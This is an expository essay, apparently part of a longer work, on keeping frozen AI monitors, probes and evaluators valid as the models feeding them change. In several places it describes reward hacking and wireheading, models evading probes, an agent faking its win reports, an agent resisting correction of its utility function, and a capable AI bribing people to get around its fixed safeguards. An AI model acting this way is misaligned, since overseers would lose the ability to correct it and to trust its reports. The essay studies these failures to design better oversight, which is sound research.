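If neural networks tended to develop the same concepts, engineers could often reconnect a component even when they couldn't check the theorem's conditions. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a similar idea in 2024, the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text.

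*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of the evidence for the hypothesis was an artefact of model size. The paper compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with matching texts. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how similar each pair of inputs is in one model with how similar the matching pair is in the other. Wider models score higher on it by chance. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, which favours deeper models because they have more pairs to choose from.

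To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the texts so that they no longer matched the images, then rescaled each score so that a score typical of shuffled data became zero. With this correction, the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45.

The correction affected a measure based on neighbours much less. For each image, this measure takes the ten most similar images in the vision model and counts how many of their texts are also among the ten most similar in the language model. Chance alone would give an overlap of about 1%. The overlap's correlation with capability stayed near 0.85 after the correction. As capability rose, the models became more similar in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart the inputs were.

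*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. For each model, the paper finds the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs into one network, then counts the links that two models share. This overlap also tended to rise with capability after the correction.

They then gave each shared link less weight if its length differed between the models. A 5% difference in length reduced a link's weight to about 0.95 under their most tolerant setting and to less than 0.01 under a stricter one. As the settings became stricter, agreement weakened and the trend with capability flattened.

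Two models can have all the same neighbour relations and still produce very different scores on a frozen probe. The shared structure makes it more plausible that an engineer can build a new connection to the probe, but it doesn't preserve the old one.

Agreement may also be limited to how models represent their inputs. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.875 between language models before they reach a decision and 0.274 afterwards. The first number may be inflated for the reasons Gröger and colleagues give, but the size of the drop suggests that a component that detects what a request is about is more likely to work on another model than one that detects what the model is about to do.

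### Shared world or shared data

The convergence may come from shared training data rather than from the structure of reality. Developers train many models on overlapping collections from the internet, which reflect people's choices about what to photograph, write about and record. Two models could therefore represent cars similarly because both learned from people's photographs and descriptions of cars. A model trained mainly on protein structures or telescope data might develop quite different concepts.

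In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small image and language models and varied the proportion of training examples that each pair had in common. The models' representations generally became more similar as this proportion grew.

Shared tasks had a similar effect. In another experiment, two networks saw identical images of coloured shapes and digits but learned to label different features, such as the shape or the digit. The more features they both labelled, the more similar their representations became. Similarity tracked overlap most closely when both data and tasks overlapped.

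These experiments show that shared data can increase similarity, but not that shared data explains all of the similarity. The two halves of an image collection can have no examples in common and still show the same kinds of object, photographed in the same ways. Li and colleagues also used only small models and compared only models with the same architecture.

*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) gives reasons to think that shared data doesn't fully explain why models have similar structure. Vision and language models have little training data directly in common, yet they share some structure. Architecture alone can't explain this, because untrained networks with the same architectures show almost no similarity. But photographs and texts both reflect what interests people, so comparing vision with language doesn't remove the human influence.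 The paper describes how to separate the effects of shared data from those of shared world structure as an open question.

The inputs used to compare models add to the difficulty. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation depends on the input as well as the model, so similarity is unlikely to come from the models alone. If people selected all the test images and texts, a high score shows similarity only on the kinds of things people select.

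The cause matters little to someone moving a filter to the next version of a chatbot, as long as developers keep training on human text and images. It matters more for an agent that learns from its own experiments, because its data could differ greatly from anything people have recorded. There is little direct evidence about such agents. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence between models that predict the effects of actions as largely unexplored.

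## Fixing what the component reads

If an owner can't count on the next model to keep the concepts a component needs, they could also freeze the part that supplies those concepts. In the notation h(φ(x)), this means fixing some or all of φ along with h. The boiler's owners could seal the Fahrenheit sensor and the rule in one box, so no technician could replace one without the other. As long as the sensor didn't age, the same water would always get the same result, and last spring's test results would still hold this spring.

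### A fixed evaluator in a system that rewrites itself

The most ambitious plan of this kind is GOLEM, AI researcher Ben Goertzel's design for a system that replaces most of its own software but keeps its goal. Goertzel sketched the design in *"Chinese Parent Theorem"?* (2010), before it had that name. The title comes from a friend's joke that such a system needs a traditional Chinese parent to keep reminding it of its original goals.

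| Part | What it does | Fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal evaluator | Scores each possible future world by how well it fulfils the goal | Yes |
| Tester | Checks how well a candidate predictor would have forecast the past | Yes |
| Metaprogram | Runs the search, installs the winners and divides up the computing time | Yes |
| Repository | Stores past actions, internal states and information about the environment | Grows |
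| Predictor | Estimates the odds that a program will lead to a given future world | No |
| Searcher | Looks for better programs | No |
| Operating program | Controls what the system does | No |

The metaprogram chooses the operating program with the highest expected score. Suppose the goal evaluator scores a warm building at 1, a cold building at 0 and a burst boiler at −50. The predictor estimates that program A leads to these outcomes with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and program B with probabilities of 0.97, 0 and 0.03. The expected scores are 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 for A and 0.97 − 1.50 = −0.53 for B, so the metaprogram installs A.

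The goal also includes preserving this architecture, so a program that would delete the evaluator gets a low score. Goertzel conjectured that the system would provably keep its architecture while pursuing its goal, assuming that the goal evaluator works correctly and nobody interferes with the hardware. He had partly completed a proof when he published the sketch. *GOLEM* (Goertzel, 2014) offers an "informal but careful argument" that such a system may keep its initial goals while radically improving its intelligence.

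The assumption about the evaluator becomes harder to defend as the predictor improves. If a better predictor describes a boiler by the stress at each point in the steel, an evaluator that scores only "intact" and "burst" has nothing to score, a problem de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. The metaprogram could require every predictor to report in the old terms. The evaluator would keep working, but the translation from stress to "intact" would then happen inside the predictor, which isn't fixed.

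The tester offers some protection, because a predictor that described burst boilers as intact would do badly on past records. But two predictors can give the same answer for every boiler on record and different answers for one made of a new alloy, and none of the fixed parts can show which is right. The search also favours programs whose results the predictor wrongly describes as good, much as training a policy favours answers that a reward model overrates.

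One reader of the sketch wanted a proof that the system wouldn't "wirehead", or get high scores without achieving the goal. Goertzel replied that it could wirehead only by modifying its architecture or its evaluator. But the repository also matters, because the tester uses it to choose predictors. A faulty sensor could fill the repository with false readings, and the tester would then prefer predictors that matched them, even though every fixed part was working as designed.

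Goertzel thought that preserving a formally defined goal was probably not the hardest problem. He considered it harder to build an evaluator that updates a goal's details as the world changes but keeps its spirit. One of his ideas was to base the evaluator on people's combined wishes, but he expected contact with the system to change those wishes and eventually move the goal away from the original. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) allows for this by treating moderated change as an alternative to a fixed goal.

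### Reading a frozen copy

Developers can also train one copy of a language model as the policy and keep another copy frozen for a probe to read. The frozen copy processes the policy's output, and the probe scores the frozen copy's activations.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used this arrangement to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. They started with Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT as the policy. One pair of probes found factual claims in its answers and estimated which were false, and the policy then had to maintain, retract or correct each suspect claim. A second pair, the reward probes, scored the retractions and corrections, and read the frozen copy during training. The researchers had fitted the probes to labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model that could search the web.

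A frozen copy fixes both h and φ, so the same text always gets the same score. The policy can raise its reward only by writing different text. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the frozen probes instead read the model being trained, so that model could lower their scores by changing its activations while still giving harmful answers.

After 360 training steps, the full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. It wrote 32 versions of each retraction or correction and used the reward probes to pick the best. Of the 58 percentage points, 10 came from the policy making fewer false claims and 13 from fixing or retracting claims. The other 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer as the policy wrote it, which seemed to make the rest of the answer more careful. The untrained model also reduced hallucinations by roughly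 31% when it inserted its own corrections, so training accounts for only part of the improvement.

There was little sign that the policy had learned to fool the copy. The policy made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it hadn't simply become vaguer. Gemini preferred the policy's answers to the original model's in 50.9% of 1,000 comparisons. But Gemini had labelled the probes' training data and measured the final hallucination rate too, so these results could miss an error that Gemini makes consistently. The researchers checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

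The frozen copy's contribution is less clear. After training, the reward probes chose corrections about as well from the policy's own activations as from the frozen copy's. Using the copy may have removed the pressure to change the policy's activations, or the training may have been too short to change them much. A policy trained with probes that read its own activations would help separate these explanations, but the main comparisons don't include one. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further optimisation might teach a policy to evade the probes.

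The main drawback of a frozen copy is that it may not be able to interpret what a stronger model writes. For example, a later model might describe a drug interaction that researchers discovered after the copy's training ended. If the copy's activations are much the same for a true account as for a false one, no probe that reads them can tell the accounts apart. Prasad and colleagues' experiment didn't test this, because the policy was no stronger than the copy on standard benchmarks. The policy scored 67.2% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, compared with 69.2% for the original model.

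A frozen copy's activations also show only how the copy processes the text, not what the model that wrote it was computing. If that model lies fluently, its own activations may reveal that it represents the claim as false, while the copy processes the claim as an ordinary sentence. A probe on a frozen copy therefore loses some of the advantage that probes have over text filters, and the owner has to pay to run two models.

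### Keeping a changing model readable

Owners can also let the model change but require it to produce something the old component can still use. Yantao Shen and colleagues developed an early version of this approach in 2020 for image search. Such a service stores an embedding, a list of numbers, for each picture in its collection. A new network would normally produce embeddings that can't be compared with the stored ones, so the service would have to process the whole collection again. Shen's team avoided this by training the new network to minimise

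loss with a new classifier + λ × loss with the old, frozen classifier,

where λ sets how much compatibility matters. The new embeddings then have to work with both classifiers.

Shen's method rewards the network when the old classifier gives the correct label, whereas training against a frozen probe for harmful content rewards the model whenever the probe's score is low, even if the content is harmful. An owner could apply Shen's idea to a safety probe by requiring labelled harmful prompts to keep scoring high and labelled harmless ones to keep scoring low. The probe could still misjudge prompts unlike the labelled ones, and the requirement might hold back improvements elsewhere in the model.

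An owner who has no control over training can instead convert the activations to a fixed format. Duan found that fine-tuning usually moves a safety distinction instead of erasing it, so a steadier way of reading the activations could help. Tim Bakker and Christos Louizos tested one in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. Their probes read the angles between a prompt's activations and those of a set of reference prompts, called anchors. With 300 anchors, the probe receives 300 numbers, whatever the size of the model. Bakker and Louizos had the most success when they joined the activations from several layers into one list before measuring the angles.

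After fine-tuning, the anchored probes lost between 0.1 and 4.2 points of AUC, compared with about 5 to 10 points for ordinary probes. These probes used anchor activations from the old model. Running the anchors through the updated model made the losses larger in several cases, in one from 3.3 to 5.8 points. These results don't fit the explanation that the update rotates all activations together and preserves the angles between them, because the angles would be preserved only if the anchors were updated too. Part of the advantage may come from combining layers, because anchored probes that read a single layer did worse than ordinary probes on the larger of the two models.

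The fixed format also let the researchers move probes between models. On multiple-choice questions, a probe trained on a model with 1 billion parameters reached an AUC of 0.948 on a model with 70 billion, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained on the larger model. Safety probes transferred less well. The average AUC of a probe that predicted a model's own judgement of whether its answer was safe fell from 0.998 to 0.723, and its recall at a 10% false-positive rate fell from 99.5% to 61.6%. Choosing the source model by its results on other models raised these figures to 0.890 and 76.0%. These recall figures assume that a new threshold is set for each model, and Shire and Kim's results suggest that reusing an old threshold could do worse.

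### A brain that adapts to its decoder

The clearest example of an upstream system adapting to a frozen component comes from neuroscience. In *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, Ganguly and Carmena (2009) implanted electrodes in the motor cortex of two macaque monkeys. They recorded the neurons while the monkeys moved their arms, then fitted a decoder, a formula that turned the neurons' firing into the position of a cursor. The monkeys then had to move the cursor to one of eight targets using only their neural activity.

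The decoder stayed the same for up to 19 days and used 15 neurons in one monkey and 10 in the other. Both monkeys became faster and more accurate with daily practice. In the longest experiment, performance levelled off after day 8, and the neurons' activity settled into a stable pattern. By then the monkey could control the cursor well from the start of each session.

When the researchers fitted a new decoder to the same neurons, the monkeys performed worse, even though the new decoder predicted arm movements about as well as the old one. Their accuracy recovered quickly once the researchers put the old decoder back. When the researchers refitted the decoder every day, performance varied more and no stable pattern emerged. In this case, keeping the component fixed helped the system feeding it to adapt.

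One monkey even learned to use a decoder with randomly shuffled weights. The decoder could not predict the monkey's arm movements, but after a few days of practice the monkey reached the target in 94% of its attempts. Lebedev (2017), in *Commentary: Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, finds the evidence that monkeys can learn a fixed decoder very convincing, but is less convinced by the account of what changed in the brain. For example, the monkeys might have controlled the cursor by pressing against their arm restraints in different directions.

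The worst-case proof showed that a flexible upstream system could make a fixed rule return any pattern of verdicts, and the shuffled decoder is a benign case of this. The monkeys could see the cursor and got a drink when it reached the target, so they adapted in a way that made the decoder work. A language model trained to lower a probe's score adapts just as readily, but in a way that stops the probe from flagging things. Whether adaptation helps a frozen component therefore depends on whether the upstream system is rewarded for correct verdicts or for particular verdicts, whether or not they are correct.

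The experiment also depended on stable hardware. The researchers could record 75 to 100 neurons on a typical day, but they built the decoder on the small group that gave the same signals for weeks. Removing three neurons from the decoder's input cut accuracy by more than half.

### Where the freezing has to stop

Each part that an owner freezes depends in turn on another part. The table follows the boiler's owners as they freeze more and more.

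| What the owners have frozen | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| The rule | New software averages the readings over ten minutes instead of ten seconds, and the rule acts too late |
| The rule and all the software | A technician fits a Celsius sensor |
| The rule, the software and the sensor | Limescale coats the sensor, which responds too slowly |
| All of these, with a clean sensor | The owners move the boiler to La Paz, where water boils at about 88°C, before the rule acts |

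The same happens with a language model. A probe needs a fixed copy of the model, and the copy needs the same tokenizer. Even if both are fixed, people can start using an innocent phrase as a code word. Goertzel noticed a similar regress in his own design. If the goal evaluator had the same architecture as the rest of the system, it would need an evaluator of its own, which he called the grandparent. He concluded that the series has to end with something built differently, such as a person or hard-wired code.

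Freezing more parts still helps, because it reduces the number of changes that can disrupt the component and leaves the owners with fewer assumptions to check. Interface contracts, for example, are easier to keep when only one sensor can ever be attached. But freezing parts can't stop the world outside the system from changing, and each frozen part rules out some repairs and improvements.

### What a small kernel can enforce

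One way to end the regress is to ask less of the frozen component. Designers of secure computers often put the essential checks in a security kernel, a small program that protects the system however the rest of the software behaves. In *Kernels for Safety?*, Rushby (1989) asked whether a kernel could also enforce safety, and concluded that it can rigorously guarantee that certain "faults of commission" will not occur. These are faults where the system does something it shouldn't, rather than failing to do something it should.

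*A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control* (Ammann, 1994) sets out two conditions for such a kernel. The safety property must refer only to variables that the kernel controls, and nothing outside the kernel may be able to make the property false. Formally, if op* is the set of all possible sequences of operations, inside or outside the kernel, the safety property P(α) must hold for every sequence α in op*. The designers can then treat the rest of the software as if an enemy had written it.

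Traffic lights suit this approach. In normal operation, at least one of any two conflicting directions must have a red light. A light must also have been yellow for a minimum time before it turns red. The kernel can enforce both rules because every command to change a light goes through it, and it needs only a clock and a record of earlier changes, not information about whether any cars are coming.

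Yet a short circuit could turn on two conflicting green lights after the kernel had issued the right commands. Traffic lights therefore have a separate device that checks the signals themselves and switches the junction to flashing lights if it finds a conflict. This device has less information about the junction than the kernel does. Suppose a traffic engineer requires 4 seconds of yellow and then 2 seconds of red before the conflicting direction gets a green light. The device checks only for a general minimum of 2.6 seconds, so it would accept a 5-second gap between the greens, while the kernel, which has the engineer's settings, would reject it.

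Neither can rule out collisions, because a driver may ignore a red light. The regress stops here only because the designers replaced their real goal, preventing collisions, with a property of the lights.

The boiler's owners could similarly replace the rule about hot water, which depends on the sensor, with a 10-minute limit on each burn. A kernel that controls the fuel valve could enforce that limit using only a clock. With a 20-kilowatt burner and 200 kilograms of water, one burn adds at most 12 megajoules, enough to heat the water by about 14°C, however wrong the sensor is. The limit slows the heating, but repeated burns could still boil the water. The calculation assumes that the valve closes and that nobody installs a larger burner.

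A kernel could refuse any payment above $100 by an AI agent if every payment had to go through it. But it could not guarantee that the agent never pays a fraudster, because the kernel doesn't control whether someone is a fraudster. Most of what filters, probes and reward models target is also outside a kernel's control.

### Agents that protect their own utility function

A capable agent may be able to edit its own utility function, so its designers may want it to have no reason to. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves that whether the agent has such a reason depends on how it evaluates changes to itself.

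Suppose a chess-playing agent gets a utility of 1 for each win and wins 60% of its games. It discovers a command that would replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. If it ran the command, its later self would have no reason to play well and would win only 5% of its games. The table shows the agent's expected utility per game.

| How the agent values the change | Keep the function | Replace it | Result |
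|---|---|---|---|
| By the utility function it will have afterwards | 0.60 | 1.00 | Replaces it |
| By its current function, ignoring the effect on its later moves | 0.60 | 0.60 | Has no preference |
| By its current function, foreseeing that effect | 0.60 | 0.05 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues call an agent of the last type realistic. They prove that if it starts with an optimal policy, it will keep acting optimally by its original utility function, whatever changes it makes to itself. The result covers every situation the agent actually reaches. It holds even if the agent can make any change at any time, so its designers wouldn't have to block or punish changes to the function. But the proof assumes that the agent knows what each change would do.

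The proof also assumes that the function's inputs keep their form. In this model, the function scores a history of actions and percepts, so, like AIXI's, it avoids an ontological crisis, but nothing guarantees what the percepts indicate. Everitt and colleagues point out that their result doesn't rule out the chess agent changing the chessboard program so that it reports wins the agent hasn't earned.

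The agent may have a reason to alter the program. If the altered program reported a win every time, the agent's current utility function would give it 1 per game instead of 0.60. The same calculation that leads the agent to protect its utility function would then lead it to corrupt the function's input.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL (2026)* describes a related safeguard, a gate that forecasts and scores the result of learning from a new experience before the agent learns from it. The researchers also tested agents that had no gate and kept training on a frozen reward model. This was enough where the reward model already captured the true reward. Where it didn't, as in the Absent Supervisor task, the agents exploited the reward and their performance collapsed.

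In another task, an agent has to water tomatoes but can also make them all look watered. With only a frozen reward model, the apparent reward rose well above what was achievable, while the agent's true performance fell. The gate prevented this, but only by using a world model that could distinguish watered tomatoes from ones that only looked watered. The safeguard therefore relied on someone having already worked out what the input indicates.

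Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist attempts to change its utility function, which is a further difficulty if its designers got the function wrong. Suppose the designers discover that the chessboard program has been reporting draws as wins, and they write a new utility function to correct for this. An agent that has been collecting easy draws would expect to score less by its current function after the change, so it would have a reason to prevent it.

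## Replacing the component against a fixed standard

Freezing a component also preserves any mistakes in it, just as an agent that protects its utility function protects the mistakes in that function. The other main remedy for staleness is to let the component change and freeze a set of cases with known answers instead. When something upstream changes, the owners look for a new component that gets those cases right. Researchers did this on a small scale by refitting a probe after every training step, using the same 1,500 labelled texts.

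In the boiler example, the fixed cases could be the four baths of water, each with its correct verdict. After the switch to Celsius, the owners can try new limits until one gives the correct verdict for all four baths, even if nobody has told them that the units changed.

The strongest argument for the approach is that the baths contain the danger itself, so they still work after a change of sensor, format or model that would break a rule written for one kind of reading. Replacing the component also lets the owners correct one that was wrong from the start.

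However, any limit from 80 to just under 100 passes in all four baths, so the baths don't fully determine the new limit. A limit of 99 would leave the fuel on at 98°C, although the original rule acted at 93°C.

### Evaluators that serve for one epoch

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to AI agents that improve by rewriting their own software. A search program repeatedly edits an agent's code, tests the result, and builds on the versions that do well. With a fixed evaluator, the scores eventually stop separating good versions from better ones. In one run, a fixed reviewer eventually accepted all 75 of an AI writer's test papers, whereas people had accepted a far smaller share of the real papers in the same dataset.

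The name combines two ideas. The Red Queen hypothesis in biology holds that species must keep adapting because their competitors do too. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that this will help. The new system repeats four steps:

1. It freezes one evaluator, which scores all the agents for a period called an epoch.
2. Meanwhile, the search produces new versions of the evaluator and tests them on cases with known answers.
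3. At a checkpoint, the version with the best result on these cases takes over. In a tie, the old evaluator stays.
4. If the evaluator changes, the system deletes every score that depended on the old one.

For paper reviewing, the cases are 100 research papers that people accepted or rejected. For proof grading, they are 100 human-graded proofs of mathematical Olympiad problems.

Candidates may have answered different numbers of cases, so the system compares cautious estimates of their accuracy. The estimate for a candidate with S right answers and F wrong ones is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, a standard way to model an unknown success rate from such counts. A candidate with 9 right answers out of 10 gets 0.64, and one with 85 out of 100 gets 0.78, so the system ranks the second higher.

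*Who evaluates the evaluator* (2026), Iacob and colleagues' summary for general readers, describes this as promoting a challenger only when it is fairly certain to be better. Comparing two lower bounds gives a weaker guarantee. If the candidate with 9 out of 10 were the current evaluator, it would be replaced, even though it has about an even chance of being the more accurate of the two.

If the system keeps old scores after a replacement, they can distort the comparison between agents. Suppose a lenient reviewer accepted 18 of writer A's 20 papers, and a strict new reviewer would accept only 4 of them. The new reviewer accepts 8 of 20 papers by writer B, who joined later. With the old scores, A would lead B by 90% to 40%, even though B's papers do better under the current standard. When the researchers kept the old scores in a control run, the ranking of agents hardly changed after a replacement,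 with a correlation of at least 0.90 between the old and new rankings.

The system keeps the papers so that a new reviewer can score them again, but rescoring takes computing time. To limit this, the system can change reviewers only at checkpoints, which come after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on. In a run of 12,288 evaluations, it would have to redo at most 16,383 scores in total. If it could change reviewers after every evaluation, the maximum would be about 75 million.

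### Better writers, mixed proofs

The clearest gains were in paper writing. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of papers by a writer that had developed alongside changing reviewers, 1.78 times the 21.8% rate for a writer developed with a fixed reviewer and a similar amount of search. The best writer took about five times as much search and reached 40.5%, 1.86 times the fixed-reviewer rate.

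Only AI reviewers judged these papers, and they disagreed widely. Their acceptance rates for the first co-evolved writer's papers ranged from 2% to 81%. One of the four reviewers also came from the same search as the writers. Excluding that reviewer lowers the ratio from 1.78 to 1.64, so its inclusion explains only a little of the advantage.

The results for proofs were weaker. Three AI graders marked solutions to 20 problems.

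| Prover | Mean score (0–7) | Full marks from the co-evolved grader | Full marks from the other two graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline designed by people | 4.07 | 55% | 55% |
| Fixed evaluator | 3.73 | 45% | 45% |
| Co-evolved, shorter search | 3.73 | 45% | 45% |
| Co-evolved, longer search | 4.33 | 60% | 42.5% |

The last prover has the highest mean, but without the co-evolved grader its mean is 4.03, below the 4.08 of the human-designed pipeline. The graders agreed on how many of the other provers' solutions deserved full marks. They disagreed only about the last prover's, and by only three or four proofs across 20 problems. The prover may have learned to exploit its own grader's weaknesses. But that grader agreed best with human grades on a separate set of proofs, so it may have been right where the others were wrong.

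In programming, the co-evolved coder solved 23 of 28 held-out tasks, and the coder from a fixed-evaluator search solved 21. The system also promoted seven reviewers in turn to judge the coder's patches, or proposed code changes. Six of them accepted 82% to 100% of the patches that failed the tests. Each had done well enough on the fixed cases to take over only because its competitors were no better.

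The seventh reviewer accepted 21% of the failing patches but only 35% of the passing ones. By then the search had already produced its best coder, so the reviewers' verdicts probably explain little of the improvement. The edits may have helped in another way, since 83% of the accepted code changes affected both roles or code that the coder and reviewer shared.

Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed cases limit how far an evaluator can improve. If every candidate answered all 100 cases, each replacement would have to get more of them right, so there could be at most 100 replacements. Once an evaluator got all 100 right, the cases couldn't measure further improvement. Even accurate cases limit the evaluator to the distinctions they test, and it learns any bias they contain.

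The baseline's reviewer accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones, so the researchers also tried adding a second objective. They still tested new reviewers on the fixed cases, but gave them credit for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and 29 to 31% of the co-evolved writers' papers, but its accuracy on held-out human papers was 80%, compared with 88% for the baseline's reviewer. The similar acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups of papers were similarly good, and nobody had established which AI-written papers deserved acceptance.

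### Goals that grow back

The Red Queen system keeps its scoring software and fixed cases where the agents can't edit them. Goertzel, whose GOLEM design relied on a fixed evaluator, argued in 2024 that parts designed to be unchangeable won't stay that way in an AI system as capable as a person. He expects such a system to find ways around them, or to bargain with or bribe people to make the changes. He also doubts that a permanent copy of any set of human goals would be coherent, because human goals are ambiguous and keep changing.

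Goertzel would instead give the system a metagoal, a goal about how its other goals may change. Let G(t) be its goals at time t, and let d measure the distance between two sets of goals. The metagoal is to satisfy

d(G(t + N), G(t)) < c × d(G(t), G(t − N)),

where N is a fixed interval and c is less than 1. Each change must therefore be smaller than the one before. If c is 0.5 and the first change has size 8, the next must be smaller than 4, the one after that smaller than 2, and all the later changes together smaller than 8. With c at 0.9, the later changes could add up to almost 72.

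This contraction condition slows changes to the goals but doesn't return the goals to where they started. If the first change was a mistake, the system can keep it forever. Goertzel also expects random disturbances to keep causing small changes, which can accumulate. After 10,000 independent changes of size 1 in random directions, the goals would typically be about 100 from where they began. He only sketches the proofs, and he lists seven ways the argument could fail, including a distance measure that misses something important.

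In July 2026, Goertzel's essay *Goals That Grow Back* added a way for a system to recover a goal after someone deletes the explicit statement of it. Nothing would restore a goal that existed only as a sentence in a language model's prompt. But an honest person who somehow lost their explicit commitment to honesty would still notice deceptions, find evasion an effort and remember the consequences of earlier lies. Goertzel thinks the person would probably rebuild the commitment from these habits and memories. He calls a goal that a system can rebuild this way "possessed".

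He imagines a dial that shows how far a system is from holding its goal securely, with 0 as fully secure. A system has the goal if its ordinary activity keeps lowering the reading and damage raises it only in proportion to the damage's severity. The goal then survives as long as the system lowers the reading faster than damage raises it.

Suppose the dial starts at 0, each round of self-modification and damage adds 3 to it, and repair then halves it. The dial never goes above 6, however many rounds there are. If repair instead removes 2 per round, the dial rises by 1 each time and reaches 100 after 100 rounds, although no single round looks alarming. A system that allows more time for repair can therefore make larger changes.

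Goertzel argues that a system needs both a gate, which checks its deliberate modifications, and a weave, the web of memories and connections from which its goal can be restored. A gate alone doesn't stop forgetting, corrupted storage or quiet tampering, so the goal is gradually lost even if nobody proposes a change. If the system has only a weave, a single large modification can destroy the goal and everything that could restore it. The gate should therefore compare each proposed change with the system's current capacity for repair, and refuse a change while the system is still recovering from the last one.

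The proposal also suggests practical tests. One is to repair the same damage by different routes. If the routes restore different goals, the system never had one definite goal. Another is to damage a copy of the system in controlled ways and measure how long its goal takes to return. Goertzel says such tests are possible on his group's software now, but describes the experiments as still to come. His examples are mostly of brains recovering abilities such as sight after an injury, which is weak evidence that an AI system would recover its values.

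A reader of the essay objected that the dial can't distinguish damage from a justified change of mind, so if the system had good reason to revise a goal, its repair process might restore the old one. The objection seems right, and it limits how much regrowth can help with staleness. A goal regrown from memories of an outdated world model may return intact but not fit the new model.

### Innate reactions as a training signal

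Goertzel's repair process relies on the system's own memories. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks the brain has a more independent check. His preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) divides the brain into two parts. One part, including the cortex, starts out random and learns a world model. The other, including the hypothalamus and brainstem, is specified by genes and produces innate reactions, such as fright at a spider.

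Genes can't connect fright directly to the concept of a spider, because the cortex has to learn that concept and no gene determines which neurons will represent it. On Byrnes's account, innate reactions avoid this problem by having their own inputs. A simple visual system in the brainstem can respond to something that looks and moves roughly like a spider, without help from the cortex. The resulting fright also trains a separate predictor, which takes input from the world model. The predictor learns which thoughts tend to precede a fright, so eventually just expecting a spider makes the person nervous.

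In the notation h(φ(x)), the innate reaction is a frozen h with its own frozen φ. The predictor is a second h that keeps adjusting as the world model changes. The innate reaction does the same job as the Red Queen system's fixed cases, but it provides new answers throughout life.

The account fits some familiar facts about fear. In replies to readers of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes considers someone who sees a spider jump out from an exercise bike. One such fright teaches the predictor to treat exercise bikes as very weak evidence of danger, perhaps too weak to notice. Frights from five bikes in different places would make the effect obvious, and many uneventful encounters would remove it. Simpler theories of learning predict much the same, so these facts don't favor Byrnes's account over them. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* praises the account as a synthesis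 of the literature. It was written by a researcher who had proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specific training signals into the brain, and the praise shows agreement between theorists but doesn't test the account experimentally.

Byrnes's account also needs a way to turn learning off. When people see a friend smile, the thought of pleasure can weakly activate the predictor for their own pleasure, which may be part of how empathy works. But the people watching aren't necessarily feeling pleasure, so the innate signal would train this response away as an error. Byrnes therefore proposes that the predictor learns only while people are attending to their own feelings. An updating process without such a rule would remove something useful.

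It is unclear how much upstream change the brain has to cope with. Byrnes points out that adults can recall and understand memories from decades earlier, which suggests that the brain's representations stay mostly stable after early childhood. If so, the brain may be a poor guide to an AI system whose developers replace its representations every few months.

Innate reactions are also crude. Newly hatched geese normally learn to follow their mother, but they can learn to follow a boot or a box. Brief, simple cues may be good enough for a gosling, because its mother is usually the first large moving thing it sees. No equally simple cue distinguishes a harmful request from a harmless one, so the designers of an AI system would still need people to judge which requests are harmful.

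### Stale or wrongly updated

A component that nobody can update goes stale as the parts feeding it change. An owner can avoid this by retesting and replacing a probe after every upstream change, but each replacement may be worse than the probe before it.

The better choice depends on how often frozen components go stale and how often their replacements are worse. Duan's frozen probes rarely went stale after compression, so replacing them then might not be worth the risk of choosing worse ones. Replacement makes more sense after fine-tuning, which often damaged the probes.

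Testing each new version reduces the risk of a bad update, but a test covers only that version. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a 2026 paper, argues from theory and experiments that tests of a language model's visible answers can't reliably show whether it will stay aligned after its next update. To see why, suppose two toy models each multiply their input by a and then by b, where a is 1 and b is 2 in the first model, and a is 10 and b is 0.2 in the second. Both double every input, so no test of their outputs can tell them apart. If an update adds 0.1 to b in each, the first multiplies its input by 2.1 and the second by 3.

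A replaceable evaluator's results on the fixed cases are weak evidence of how the next version will perform, so its owners have to rerun the cases after every update. They also have to keep whoever proposes the updates from changing the cases, the answers or the rule for choosing a winner.

### Choosing and renewing the cases

The choice of cases determines much of what the component will detect. For the Red Queen system's code reviewers, the researchers paired a patch that passed the tests with one that failed for each task. They picked failing patches that were nearly correct, passing 91% of the tests on average. These pairs reward a reviewer for noticing subtle errors, but careless or deliberately harmful patches might look quite different.

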